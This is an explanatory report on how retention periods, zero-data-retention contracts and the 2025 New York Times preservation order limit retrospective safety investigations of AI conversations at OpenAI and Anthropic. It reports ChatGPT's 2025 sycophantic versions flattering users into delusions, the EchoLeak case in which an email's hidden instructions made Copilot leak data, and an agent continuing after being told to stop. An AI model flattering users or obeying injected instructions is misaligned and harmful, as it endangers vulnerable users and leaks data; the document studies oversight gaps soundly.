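# How conversation retention periods and zero-data-retention contracts limit safety investigations of past AI use

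## What an investigation of past conversations needs

Companies that run AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), store people's conversations for a limited time, called the retention period, and then delete them. Some business customers have a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract, under which the provider does not store their prompts (the model's input) or outputs after answering a request, apart from stated exceptions. Deletion protects privacy, because nobody can steal, leak or subpoena a conversation that no longer exists, but it also destroys evidence. When a model turns out to have caused harm, investigators usually want to read the conversations in which the harm happened. A retrospective investigation, which begins after somebody has discovered a harm or fault, can use only the records that survive.

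*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes ChatGPT's trouble with flattery in 2025. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. Late that month, OpenAI released a version of its default model that was too eager to praise and agree. A second update, on 25 April, was bad enough that OpenAI withdrew it within days, but the company restored the March version, which had the same fault. A less validating default model, GPT-5, arrived only in August. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died.

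OpenAI was poorly placed to say how many users showed signs of self-harm or psychological distress, because its investigations team had been searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for those signs. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

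The number of people harmed by the fault between March and August is still unknown. OpenAI's estimate does not cover April or June, because it measures current traffic, from after GPT-5 replaced the flattering model. Signs of mania in a user also do not establish that ChatGPT made that user worse, and OpenAI points out that any user base of this size will include some people in distress.

### The questions and the records

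An investigator of such a case wants to know what the user and the model said, who the users were, when it began, how often it happened, and which version of the model was involved. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, lists similar items for serious incident reports: start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. Each item depends on a different record, and a provider can easily have some of these records without the others.

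Investigators need more than the visible chat to establish what was said. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what they need when the system is an agent, an AI that acts in the world through tools such as a browser. The list includes the developer's standing instructions to the model, the user's prompts, any outside material the model took in, its written reasoning, and its responses and actions. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues argue that an investigator would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning to find out why Copilot complied.

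An investigator needs a link from each conversation to an account to learn who was affected. Without that link, the investigator can't tell whom to warn or interview, or reliably count the people affected. Ten thousand alarming messages with no account information could come from ten thousand people or from a hundred. The share of messages can also differ from the share of users: OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of weekly users.

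Providers estimate how often something happens using classifier scores, the numbers or labels that automated safety systems give to conversations. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of chats, so scores are the only practical way to count. But when an event is rare, most flagged messages can be false positives. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 messages in a million are alarming, and that a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the rest. Only about 8% of the roughly 1,090 flagged messages would be alarming. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease. To learn the true proportion, investigators have to read samples of both flagged and unflagged messages, so they again need the text.

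Classifier scores can also be too low. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when ChatGPT let through content it should have blocked, the classifier had usually underestimated how severe the content was. An investigator who has the scores but not the text cannot detect this error.

Investigators need timestamps to date a fault and the model version to trace it to a particular release. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how useful these records can be in a harmless case, the company's search for why its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. Some months and model versions later, OpenAI sorted its traffic by the personality that users had chosen for the chatbot. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin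 mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This led the researchers to the cause, a reward used in training that personality.

To calculate a 175% rise since the launch, somebody must have kept the earlier text or a count made from it, and it is hard to see why anyone would have counted goblins before there was a reason to. Unlike other records, saved text can be scored later for something nobody was looking for at the time. If OpenAI had run its October classifiers on a sample of conversations from April, it could have estimated how common signs of distress were while the flattering model was in use. The start of the goblin pattern is still uncertain, because OpenAI first saw it clearly in November 2025 but acknowledges that it may have begun earlier.

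### Where a conversation may survive

Copies of a single conversation can be stored in several places, each with its own retention period. The periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer plans, and from OpenAI's data-control documentation for its API, the interface through which other companies build on its models. These periods are examples, as the rules differ by product and have changed over time.

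| Place | Example of how long it lasts | What an investigator will miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user's chat history | Anthropic: until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days in back-end storage | Whatever the user removed |
| The provider's abuse-monitoring log | OpenAI: up to 30 days by default | Anything older, and the content of ZDR customers |
| Flagged content | Anthropic: text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Harms the classifier did not catch |
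| Feedback data | Anthropic: 5 years | Conversations nobody rated or reported |
| Training copies | Anthropic: up to 5 years, de-identified | Users who refused training, and the link to the account |
| The customer's or user's own records | As long as the holder likes | Depends on the holder |

An abuse-monitoring log is a temporary record that the provider keeps to detect misuse. OpenAI's log can hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and the company may keep it for longer than 30 days where the law requires or where it needs to protect its services or other people. Application state is a separate set of data that a product feature needs to work. If a business uses the API to store whole conversations, they remain in application state until the business deletes them, which can be long after the monitoring log is gone.

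Providers keep flagged conversations longer than others. Anthropic keeps them for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven, including for its business products. But a conversation is kept this long only if a classifier marks it as a likely violation, so the retained conversations mostly show harms the company already knew how to recognise. Conversations the classifier missed are deleted on the ordinary schedule, although an investigation of a new kind of harm would probably need those most. Even when a conversation was flagged, its score can remain for up to five years after the text is deleted, and investigators then can't check the score against the text.

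Companies collect feedback data when a user presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or files a bug report. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company then stores the entire conversation but separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. An investigator can therefore read the full conversation but can't use the ID to trace it to the user. The sample is also skewed, since a user whose delusion the chatbot is reinforcing has little reason to complain.

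Outside the provider, the business that built the product or the user may have the best copy of a conversation. If the model called a third party's tool, that party may also hold some of the data, which falls under its own retention policy, according to OpenAI's documentation. Investigators can ask for all these copies, but to know whom to ask, they may need the account link they were trying to find.

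### Never made, deleted, or closed

People who complain that "the logs weren't there" may mean any of three things, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

Some records were never made, so a longer retention period would not help. Examples are the distress scores missing at OpenAI in the spring of 2025 and the text of a ZDR customer's conversations, which the provider never logs. The missing scores are the milder problem, because anyone who still has the text can score it later. Ezell and colleagues concede that a fuller investigation may not be possible under ZDR, and suggest strict eligibility rules to reduce certain kinds of incidents, such as misuse, among ZDR customers.

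Sometimes a record once existed but the provider or the user has since deleted it, so timing matters. The European Commission's code warns that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company hears of it, and it asks companies to document relevant information beforehand. It also requires them to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but that duty covers only what they gathered in tracking and reporting incidents, not every ordinary conversation that might later matter.

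Sometimes the record exists but investigators may not read it, even if they work for the company that holds it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September of that year. Users started complaining in early August, but their reports were at first hard to tell from ordinary feedback. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the company says its engineers could not examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs, because its privacy controls limit how and when they can see users' interactions, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. OpenAI now has a stricter arrangement for some business customers, which keeps their content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

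Outsiders face this obstacle far more often than employees do, but they can use a subpoena to get access. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as its IPO looms*, that several US states have subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into the safety of ChatGPT's users. A subpoena can only give investigators access to records that haven't been deleted.

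### How much is left to read

Whether deletion ruins an investigation depends mostly on the discovery lag, the time between a conversation and the moment someone learns it was harmful. If the conversation was stored at all, it is still available only as long as the lag is shorter than the retention period.

For a fault that affected many conversations, the loss is easy to work out. Let the harm run for H days at a constant rate and end g days before its discovery. Let the retention period be R days, and let c be the share of the affected traffic that the provider stored at all. On the day of discovery the store reaches back R days. The first g of those days contain no harm, which leaves R − g useful days. The useful days can be neither fewer than zero nor more than H. So:

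readable share = c × max(0, min(R − g, H)) / H

If a harm ran for 120 days and was still going on when somebody discovered it (H = 120, g = 0), the retention period was 30 days (R = 30) and the provider stored 60% of the traffic (c = 0.6), the readable share is 0.6 × 30 / 120, or 15%. If the harm had instead ended 40 days before anyone noticed, R − g would be −10, which the formula replaces with zero, so there would be nothing to read. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the next table, which keeps H at 120 and c at 0.6 and varies the rest.

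| Days between end of harm and discovery | R = 30 | R = 90 | R = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| 40 | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

No retention period can raise the share above 60%, because the other 40% of the traffic was never stored. The same calculation applies to the other places where conversations are kept, with c as the share of harmful conversations that entered that place. For content flagged by a classifier, R might be two years, which is long enough for almost any H. But if the classifier flagged only one in a hundred harmful conversations, c is 0.01 and the readable share cannot exceed 1%.

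Whether 15% is enough depends on what the investigator wants to know. It may be plenty for estimating how common the harm was. Opinion pollsters manage with far less, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's own October figures came from a statistical sample. If investigators found 300 harmful conversations in the readable 15%, they could put the total at about 2,000. That estimate assumes that the rate was constant and that the unstored traffic resembled the rest, which is doubtful when the unstored part belongs to businesses with special contracts. Investigators trying to find the individuals who were harmed would miss most of them. The 15% is also nearly useless for dating the start of the harm, because the surviving conversations all come from the last 30 days of the 120. The earliest conversations, which would be the most useful to compare with the previous model version, were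 deleted first.

The 15% figure also holds only on the day of discovery. Scheduled deletion continues until the company suspends it, either by its own decision or under a legal hold, which is a duty to keep records that may be evidence. If the company ends the harm at once but takes s days to suspend deletion, R − g in the formula becomes R − g − s. In the example, each day of delay loses another day of evidence, or half a percentage point of the total, so 10% is readable after ten days, 5% after twenty, and nothing after thirty. With a longer retention period of R = 180, the company could wait 60 days before it lost the first affected conversation.

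## Thirty-day logs and zero-retention contracts, 2023 to 2024

From 1 March 2023, OpenAI would train its models on text that companies sent through its API only if they opted in. Previously, it could use this text to improve its models unless they opted out. OpenAI would also keep API data for at most 30 days, to look for abuse and misuse, and then delete it unless the law required otherwise. OpenAI's *API data usage policies* (2023) sets out both changes, and its current documentation gives the same date for the training rule. TechCrunch (2023), in *OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models*, described the new terms as a response to criticism from developers and users.

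When OpenAI stopped training on API data, it lost its commercial reason to keep it. The main remaining reason was abuse monitoring, and the 2023 policy limited access accordingly. A limited number of authorised employees, and outside contractors bound to confidentiality, could read the data "solely to investigate and verify suspected abuse". On a strict reading, that rules out many retrospective investigations. It would allow an employee to investigate a customer who asked a model to write malware, but studying old logs in which a model flattered a user into a delusion would have needed some other permission, because the fault was the model's and nobody had abused it. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024), which governs personal data that business customers send to the company, was broader. It allowed OpenAI to process this data to provide and support its services, including for analytics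 and "trust and safety monitoring", which could plausibly cover a search for harmful model behaviour.

The 2023 policy also contained an early form of ZDR. Enterprise customers whose uses had a low likelihood of misuse could ask OpenAI not to store their API data at all, even for safety monitoring. Likelihood of misuse is a sensible test for harm caused by users, but a poor guide to where the model's own mistakes could do serious harm. A hospital that summarises patients' notes is very unlikely to misuse a model, but a summary that leaves out an allergy could kill someone. Under ZDR, OpenAI would have no text in which to look for the error.

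Customers still need OpenAI's approval for ZDR. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any moderation or reporting required by law. The public documentation does not require these customers to keep their own logs, though individual contracts may.

None of this applied to ChatGPT, which had separate terms. The thirty-day limit of 2023 was a rule for businesses and developers.

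### One request under three arrangements

By November 2026, OpenAI's documentation described three main arrangements for API customers: the default, Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR. To see how they differ, suppose a company with a homework app sends a pupil's question and a photograph of a worksheet to the Responses API, one of several endpoints (addresses for different API functions).

Under the default, OpenAI scans the photograph for child sexual abuse material as soon as it arrives. The model answers, and automated classifiers may label the exchange. OpenAI can then have two copies of the answer. One is in the abuse-monitoring log, which OpenAI ordinarily deletes within 30 days. The other is application state, because the Responses API stores response data for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Turning storage off does not remove the log entry.

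Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, by contrast, OpenAI leaves the prompt and response out of the abuse-monitoring log, except for images and files in rare cases, but handles application state as before. If the developer of the homework app never changed the storage setting, OpenAI's servers still keep the answer for at least 30 days. An investigator who hears that the customer "is not logged" could easily overlook this copy.

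Under ZDR, OpenAI likewise leaves the content out of the log, and it also treats the storage setting as off even if the app's request turns it on. OpenAI keeps no lasting copy of the pupil's question or the answer, but some data remains for a short time. To answer similar requests faster, the system may keep encrypted intermediate results computed from the prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that computed them. Audio output stays for an hour so that a spoken conversation can continue. If an app runs a long job in the background, the response stays on disk for roughly ten minutes so that the app can collect it. All of these periods are shorter than a discovery lag of two days.

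| What OpenAI may hold after answering | Default | Modified Abuse Monitoring | ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response in the abuse-monitoring log | Up to 30 days | Not logged | Not logged |
| Response data in application state (Responses API) | At least 30 days, unless the developer turns storage off | Same as default | None |
| Encrypted intermediate results | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
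| An image that the scan marks as possible child sexual abuse material | Kept for manual review | Kept for manual review | Kept for manual review |

Safety checks still run under ZDR, but they can detect less. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the checks that work with ZDR have so far judged each interaction individually. The company acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, as when someone repeatedly probes a model's safeguards, or when an agent keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. Suppose a user splits a dangerous question into ten harmless-looking parts, and only the tenth looks suspicious. A reviewer with a thirty-day log can read the other nine, but under ZDR there is no record of them. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system meant to close this gap.

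### When thirty days can become longer

In the 2023 policy, the only stated exception to deletion after 30 days was a legal requirement. OpenAI's documentation of November 2026 has a second exception, under which the company may keep abuse-monitoring logs for longer where this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm".

It is unclear exactly when this wording took effect for API data. *API Data Retention and Zero Data Retention Option*, a page from ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks changes to companies' terms, records very similar wording in OpenAI's enterprise privacy terms on 28 May 2026. That change concerned deleted or unsaved conversations in business workspaces, which the earlier terms had let OpenAI keep longer only to meet legal requirements. The API data clause in the same terms, which ConductAtlas captured on 9 July, still mentioned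 only a legal requirement. So the exception probably reached OpenAI's documents at different times, and a customer who read only the privacy terms that July would not have learned that it could apply to API logs.

The exception helps retrospective investigations because OpenAI can suspend deletion without waiting for a court or regulator. If staff learn that a model has been giving dangerous medical advice, they can argue that the logs are necessary to protect third parties and keep them from then on. But the exception doesn't require OpenAI to keep logs longer, so preserving the evidence depends on someone there recognising the harm and deciding to act.

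### Features that fall outside ZDR

A ZDR contract covers only some functions of an API, so a customer who has one can still leave long-lived records with the provider. Some functions cannot work without storage. OpenAI's list of functions that are not eligible for ZDR includes saved conversations, uploaded files, batches of requests, evaluations and jobs that train a customised model. If a ZDR customer uses one of these, OpenAI may store application state, in most cases until the customer deletes it. OpenAI's Assistants API keeps whole threads of messages until the developer deletes them, and OpenAI removes them from its servers 30 days later.

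Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar division for Claude. Anthropic keeps batches for 29 days, data from its code-execution containers for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. The API lets ZDR customers use these functions, and Anthropic treats their use as a choice to exempt that data from the contract. (Under its separate arrangement for American health data, the API usually rejects such requests with an error.) A programmer at a ZDR company could therefore create a month-long record without the company's lawyers knowing, which would undermine the company's privacy promises but help an investigator.

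The division matters most for agents. If a customer runs an agent on Anthropic's managed service, the transcript stays there until the customer deletes it. If the customer instead runs the agent on its own computers and calls Claude for each step, the calls are eligible for ZDR. The tools Claude uses to operate a computer, run commands or keep notes between sessions then run in the customer's environment, and the screenshots and files stay there too. Anthropic can therefore have a full transcript of one agent doing a job badly but, unless something was flagged, no text from another agent that did the same job badly.

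ZDR may also cover only part of a company. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation account, and OpenAI lets customers set it for individual projects. Anthropic's ZDR does not cover its consumer plans or its Console, the website where developers try out prompts. An investigator who learns that a company "has ZDR" still needs to find out which account, project and function handled the conversation.

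OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring logs or application state for its audio transcription endpoint, even for customers without a zero-retention contract. If a transcription model inserted words that a patient never spoke, the audio and the transcript would exist only where the customer had saved them.

### What the provider keeps under ZDR

OpenAI's clearest exception is for images. American law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material. When its scan flags an image, the company keeps it for manual review and reporting, as OpenAI confirms in a footnote to its 2026 announcement. OpenAI's documentation mentions keeping the image but does not mention keeping the surrounding conversation, so a reviewer may be unable to see what the user asked the model to do with the image.

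Anthropic's exception is much wider. If its automated safety systems flag a chat or session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for a customer with ZDR. OpenAI's standard promise is that its staff cannot review a ZDR customer's content, and the text is normally gone once the model has answered. Investigators looking into the same attack two years later may therefore still find the flagged exchange at Anthropic, but normally not at OpenAI.

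OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer where this is reasonably necessary "to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It can then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which warns a customer who has something to hide. This power helps OpenAI investigate what the customer does after the notice, but it can't recover anything from before it. Anthropic took a more general step in June 2026, when it began to require thirty-day retention for its most capable models.

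It is less clear whether Anthropic has always kept classifier scores for zero-retention customers. Anthropic now states that it keeps the results of its user-safety classifiers under ZDR to enforce its usage policy. An earlier version of its zero-retention terms did not mention these results and promised only not to log or store prompts and completions, except as needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. But Anthropic's retention schedule at the time provided for keeping scores "for all products", so the company may well have been keeping them for these customers all along.

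OpenAI describes its abuse-monitoring log as containing customer content, such as prompts and responses, and metadata derived from that content, such as classifier outputs. ZDR excludes "customer content" from the log. The more natural reading is that classifier outputs count only as metadata, which would allow OpenAI to keep them. The 2023 policy supports this reading, since it warned customers who opted out of storage that classifiers might still flag their data. Neither the log description nor the 2023 policy establishes whether OpenAI stores the flags of ZDR customers, or for how long.

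Account and usage data probably survive too. OpenAI defines "system data" as information without customer content, such as account details, usage statistics, billing records and support requests, and the ZDR terms exclude only customer content. An investigator might use these records to establish that a company was using the API in a given week, and how heavily. If the company also saved its own prompts and outputs, the investigator could match the two sets of records by date.

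The American health-privacy law HIPAA requires a health-care organisation to sign a special contract with any supplier that handles its patients' data. Anthropic at first offered this contract only to customers who qualified for zero retention, so the traffic of which it kept no text probably included medical use, where a model's mistake can do serious harm. Anthropic has since separated the two arrangements. It now tells organisations that handle patient data that they do not also need zero retention, because the health arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs rather than immediate deletion.

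### Models sold through cloud companies

Many businesses use these models through a cloud company, in which case the model's developer may not have the logs. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, offered its own modified abuse monitoring in 2023, with automated checks but no storage of prompts and completions.

Who controls the retention of Claude records depends on which version of the service the customer bought. Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS and a version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages itself. The last two follow the same retention policy as Anthropic's own API, with ZDR on request. Amazon is the processor and sets the retention controls for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version it manages. Amazon's customers can therefore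 use the same model under Amazon's rules on Bedrock or Anthropic's rules on Claude Platform on AWS. If a fault in Claude appeared on both services, Anthropic's staff could search the Claude Platform records but would need Amazon's or the customer's help with the Bedrock records.

### Anthropic's schedule in 2024

OpenAI's thirty-day log treats suspicious and ordinary API traffic alike, unless the company invokes an exception. Anthropic made the period depend on what its classifiers thought of the conversation. These are the terms that Anthropic published for its consumer and business products in 2024:

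| Data | How long Anthropic kept it |
|---|---|
| Consumer prompts and outputs, back end | Up to 90 days |
| Business prompts and outputs, back end | Up to 28 days |
| Consumer prompts and outputs after a flag | Up to 2 years |
| Classifier scores, all products | 7 years |
| Feedback data | 10 years |

The 90 days applied to back-end copies. Chats that users had saved remained in the product, under the users' control, so that users could continue them. In June, an investigator who wanted an ordinary chat from that January would have had to look in the user's own history.

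Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* gives a nearly identical schedule, with 30 days for business data instead of 28, and adds that Anthropic kept business prompts for 90 days if they might violate its usage policy. Anthropic therefore kept flagged conversations from business customers for far less time than those from consumers. By June 2026, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* listed two years for flagged business conversations, the same as for consumer ones, and five years for feedback data instead of ten. In 2025, Anthropic also began to store consumer conversations for longer if users allowed training on them.

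In the earlier example of a fault still going on after 120 days, Anthropic's back end would have held at most 90 days of unflagged consumer text, or 75% of the period. It would have held at most 28 days of unflagged business text, or 23%, and less once customers with zero retention are counted.

### What a score can show without its text

A score can remain useful for the full seven years it is kept. A score stored with a date and an account number can show that an automated system flagged a certain customer on a certain day, and whether it had flagged the same customer before. In a later dispute over what the company knew, this may matter more than the conversation itself. Scores can also show that flags for some category of harm doubled in the month after a new model came out, provided the company did not change the classifier in the same month.

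An investigator can't tell from a classifier score alone who was responsible for what. A conversation may score highly for self-harm whether the model gave a suicidal user instructions or the number of a crisis line. Some classifiers rate the prompt and the response separately, which helps, but the investigator still has only a rating of the response and can't read it.

It is also surprisingly difficult to count a rare harm from scores alone. Let f be the share of conversations that the classifier flagged, t the share of harmful conversations that it catches, and q the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The true share of harmful conversations, p, is then:

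p = (f − q) / (t − q)

In the previous section's illustration of a rare harm, t is 0.9, q is 0.001 and f is about 0.00109, and the formula gives the correct answer, about 100 in a million. But if the investigator believes q is 0.00105, an error of only 5 percent, the estimate falls to about 44 in a million. If the investigator puts q at 0.0011, the estimate falls below zero.

Estimating q this precisely requires reading a large sample of messages while the text still exists. A company that did this in 2024 and recorded the results could still make good use of its scores in 2030, but it could not interpret the scores alone. The error rates would also have to come from the same kind of traffic as the scores, because students discussing a war novel and customers debugging security software set off different false alarms, and the mix of users can shift a great deal in a year.

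Low scores are also worth keeping because they show how many conversations the classifier examined and let an investigator work out what it would have flagged at a stricter setting. The 2024 wording, under which Anthropic kept scores for all products, seems to include low ones. In its later wording for business customers, Anthropic promises to keep scores for seven years only for flagged chats. If the company now deletes the rest sooner, investigators have lost the conversations just below the threshold, which are often the most useful for learning what a classifier missed.

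### Harms that no classifier looks for

The classifiers behind the two-year period looked for violations of the usage policy, which governs what customers may do rather than how the model behaves. If a user asked whether he had discovered a new branch of mathematics, and the model fed his delusion by flattering him that he had, the conversation would not have violated the policy. Anthropic would therefore have deleted its back-end copy within 90 days.

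Later improvements in detection can't fix this. A delusion classifier built a year later can run only on new conversations and whatever old text remains, which is mostly conversations that earlier classifiers flagged for other reasons. Nobody can calculate a delusion score from a seven-year-old score for weapons or fraud, because that score contains no information about flattery.

Flagged conversations also helped improve the classifiers. Anthropic reserved the right to analyse flagged consumer conversations and train its safety team's models on them to improve enforcement of its policy. But harms that no classifier had flagged provided no examples for this work.

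The rule also has a practical basis. A provider that wanted to keep conversations longer in case they contained an unknown harm would have to keep all of them, or a random sample, and most would be the private, harmless conversations that short retention was meant to protect. A random sample would intrude much less than keeping everything, and it could still support an estimate of how common a new harm had been. Neither OpenAI's 2023 policy nor Anthropic's 2024 schedule set out a longer period for such a sample, although Anthropic allowed itself to keep anonymised or de-identified data longer for research or statistical purposes, without naming a limit.

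Records of unrecognised harms therefore survived mostly by luck. A deluded user might also have mentioned suicide and triggered a self-harm classifier, and the conversation would then have been kept for two years. Or the user might have pressed the thumbs-up button because they enjoyed the flattery, and Anthropic would then have kept the data associated with that feedback for ten years.

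## The court order that stopped OpenAI deleting conversations, 2025

From 13 May to 26 September 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep most of the conversations it would normally have deleted. The order came from a copyright lawsuit, but a safety investigator who persuaded a company to suspend deletion would face the same limits.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. It wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles for users. Other news organisations brought similar suits. The plaintiffs' best evidence would be OpenAI's output logs, which record what users asked and what the models answered.

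American law requires a company facing a lawsuit to place a legal hold on relevant records, but it only has to take reasonable steps to preserve them, in proportion to the case. The parties disagreed about whether those steps included keeping conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete. The Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024, demanding that it preserve the models' output. In a later court filing, OpenAI (2025) said it had explained its deletion practices to the newspaper's lawyers in February 2024 and that they did not object for ten months.

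### From refusal in January to the order in May

At a conference on 22 January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the exchange of evidence, refused the news organisations' request for "wholesale preservation" of the logs. But she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and what legal obstacle there was to doing so.

In another letter in May, the news organisations suggested that the number of deleted conversations was significant. The next day, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", from then until further notice. The order applied even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. She noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would set this data aside without a court order. OpenAI complained that it had no chance to answer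 the letter, in which the news organisations also accused it of deleting data in response to events in the lawsuit. It denied the accusation in a sworn declaration.

OpenAI already kept ChatGPT conversations by default before the court order, though many people believe they used to disappear after 30 days. The order applied to data that "would otherwise be deleted", and a footnote records OpenAI's statement that only a "fraction" of Free, Plus and Pro conversations had not been retained. For ChatGPT, the dispute was about that fraction, made up of chats that users had deleted and temporary chats, which users open so that they will not be saved. For the API, it was about the ordinary thirty-day logs.

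In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, explained which customers the order affected.

| Service | What OpenAI normally deleted | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Deleted and temporary chats, within 30 days | Kept |
| API without ZDR | Logs, after 30 days | Kept |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Deleted chats, within 30 days | Not covered |
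| API with ZDR | Nothing, because it had stored nothing | Not covered |

Although the last two rows look alike, only the Enterprise row describes a choice. Enterprise conversations existed, and the court could have tried to include them, but Wang made clear at a hearing on 27 May that her order did not. An order to preserve logs could not have produced the text of a ZDR customer's conversations.

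### Lost evidence and privacy

The news organisations' main argument was that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall would be more likely to delete the conversation afterwards, so the surviving chats would make the practice look rarer than it was. Wang shared this concern, and on 16 May she refused to reconsider her order. OpenAI replied that nobody had produced evidence that users behaved this way. It also argued that it already had tens of billions of saved conversations and that a random sample of those would be enough.

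If the news organisations were right, however, even a very large sample of saved chats would underestimate how often conversations contained copied articles. Suppose that users delete one conversation in ten, and that the deleted ones are five times as likely to contain a copied article. The true rate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 times the rate among the saved chats, so an estimate from a random sample of saved chats would be about 29% too low. A safety investigator has the same problem if people are more likely to use temporary chats when they ask about suicide or drugs.

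It was a little unfair to fault the news organisations for lacking evidence, since only OpenAI could look at the deleted chats. But OpenAI was right that, if a plausible guess about users were enough, almost anyone suing an AI company could stop it from deleting anything. The sensible answer was to compare deleted chats with saved ones. OpenAI proposed a way to do this, and Wang endorsed it on 27 May but left her order in force in the meantime. OpenAI later searched the preserved data to make the comparison. The result is blacked out in the public version of the news organisations' motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026), so outsiders still can't tell whether deleted chats differ from saved ones.

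OpenAI's argument was stronger for the API, because customers cannot pick out individual logs for deletion, so nobody could have used deletion to hide a particular request. But OpenAI normally had no API logs left after 30 days, which weakens its claim that it had plenty of other data to sample. The news organisations say that OpenAI destroyed virtually all of its API logs during the lawsuit.

The privacy objection was also serious. OpenAI pointed out that people use ChatGPT to plan household budgets, write wedding vows and learn about a relative's illness, and that businesses send it trade secrets. People who delete a chat or open a temporary one have chosen not to keep that conversation, and the order overrode that choice. OpenAI also calculated that its opponents had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data would be irrelevant to their claims, although the remaining 0.006%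 of ten billion conversations could still be as many as 600,000.

Wang had ordered OpenAI only to keep the data, which was less intrusive than ordering it to hand the data over. But people often ask for data once it exists, and by January 2026 the news organisations were demanding that OpenAI retrieve and share potentially millions of deleted chats (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, Ars Technica).

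OpenAI took its objection to Sidney Stein, the district judge above Wang. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025), he upheld the order on 26 June.

### The archive from April to September

*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), an agreement filed on 9 October, ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The agreement gives no date when OpenAI may delete the rest.

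OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving future logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, most of them apparently news sites. This kind of hold intrudes on far fewer people, but it works only if the investigator already knows which accounts to preserve.

Lightcap describes the remaining archive as data from April to September 2025. The April start probably reflects OpenAI's usual deletion period, because when the order came on 13 May, OpenAI would still have held data from the previous 30 days. For the flattering versions of ChatGPT described earlier, the archive would cover the 25 April update but probably miss temporary chats and API logs from about the first two weeks after the March release. A hold that began in August, when OpenAI replaced the flattering model, would have saved almost none of this spring material.

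OpenAI also stored the archive in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and Lightcap wrote that the data "can't be used for anything other than meeting legal obligations". He did not mention safety researchers, but the restriction presumably kept them out, since finding out whether a model had reinforced people's delusions would not ordinarily be a legal obligation. Even running an automated classifier over the archive and keeping only the totals would have been a use of the data. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning. At the time, it was storing a large set of conversations from the months of the flattering model, but it apparently could not check them for the same signs.

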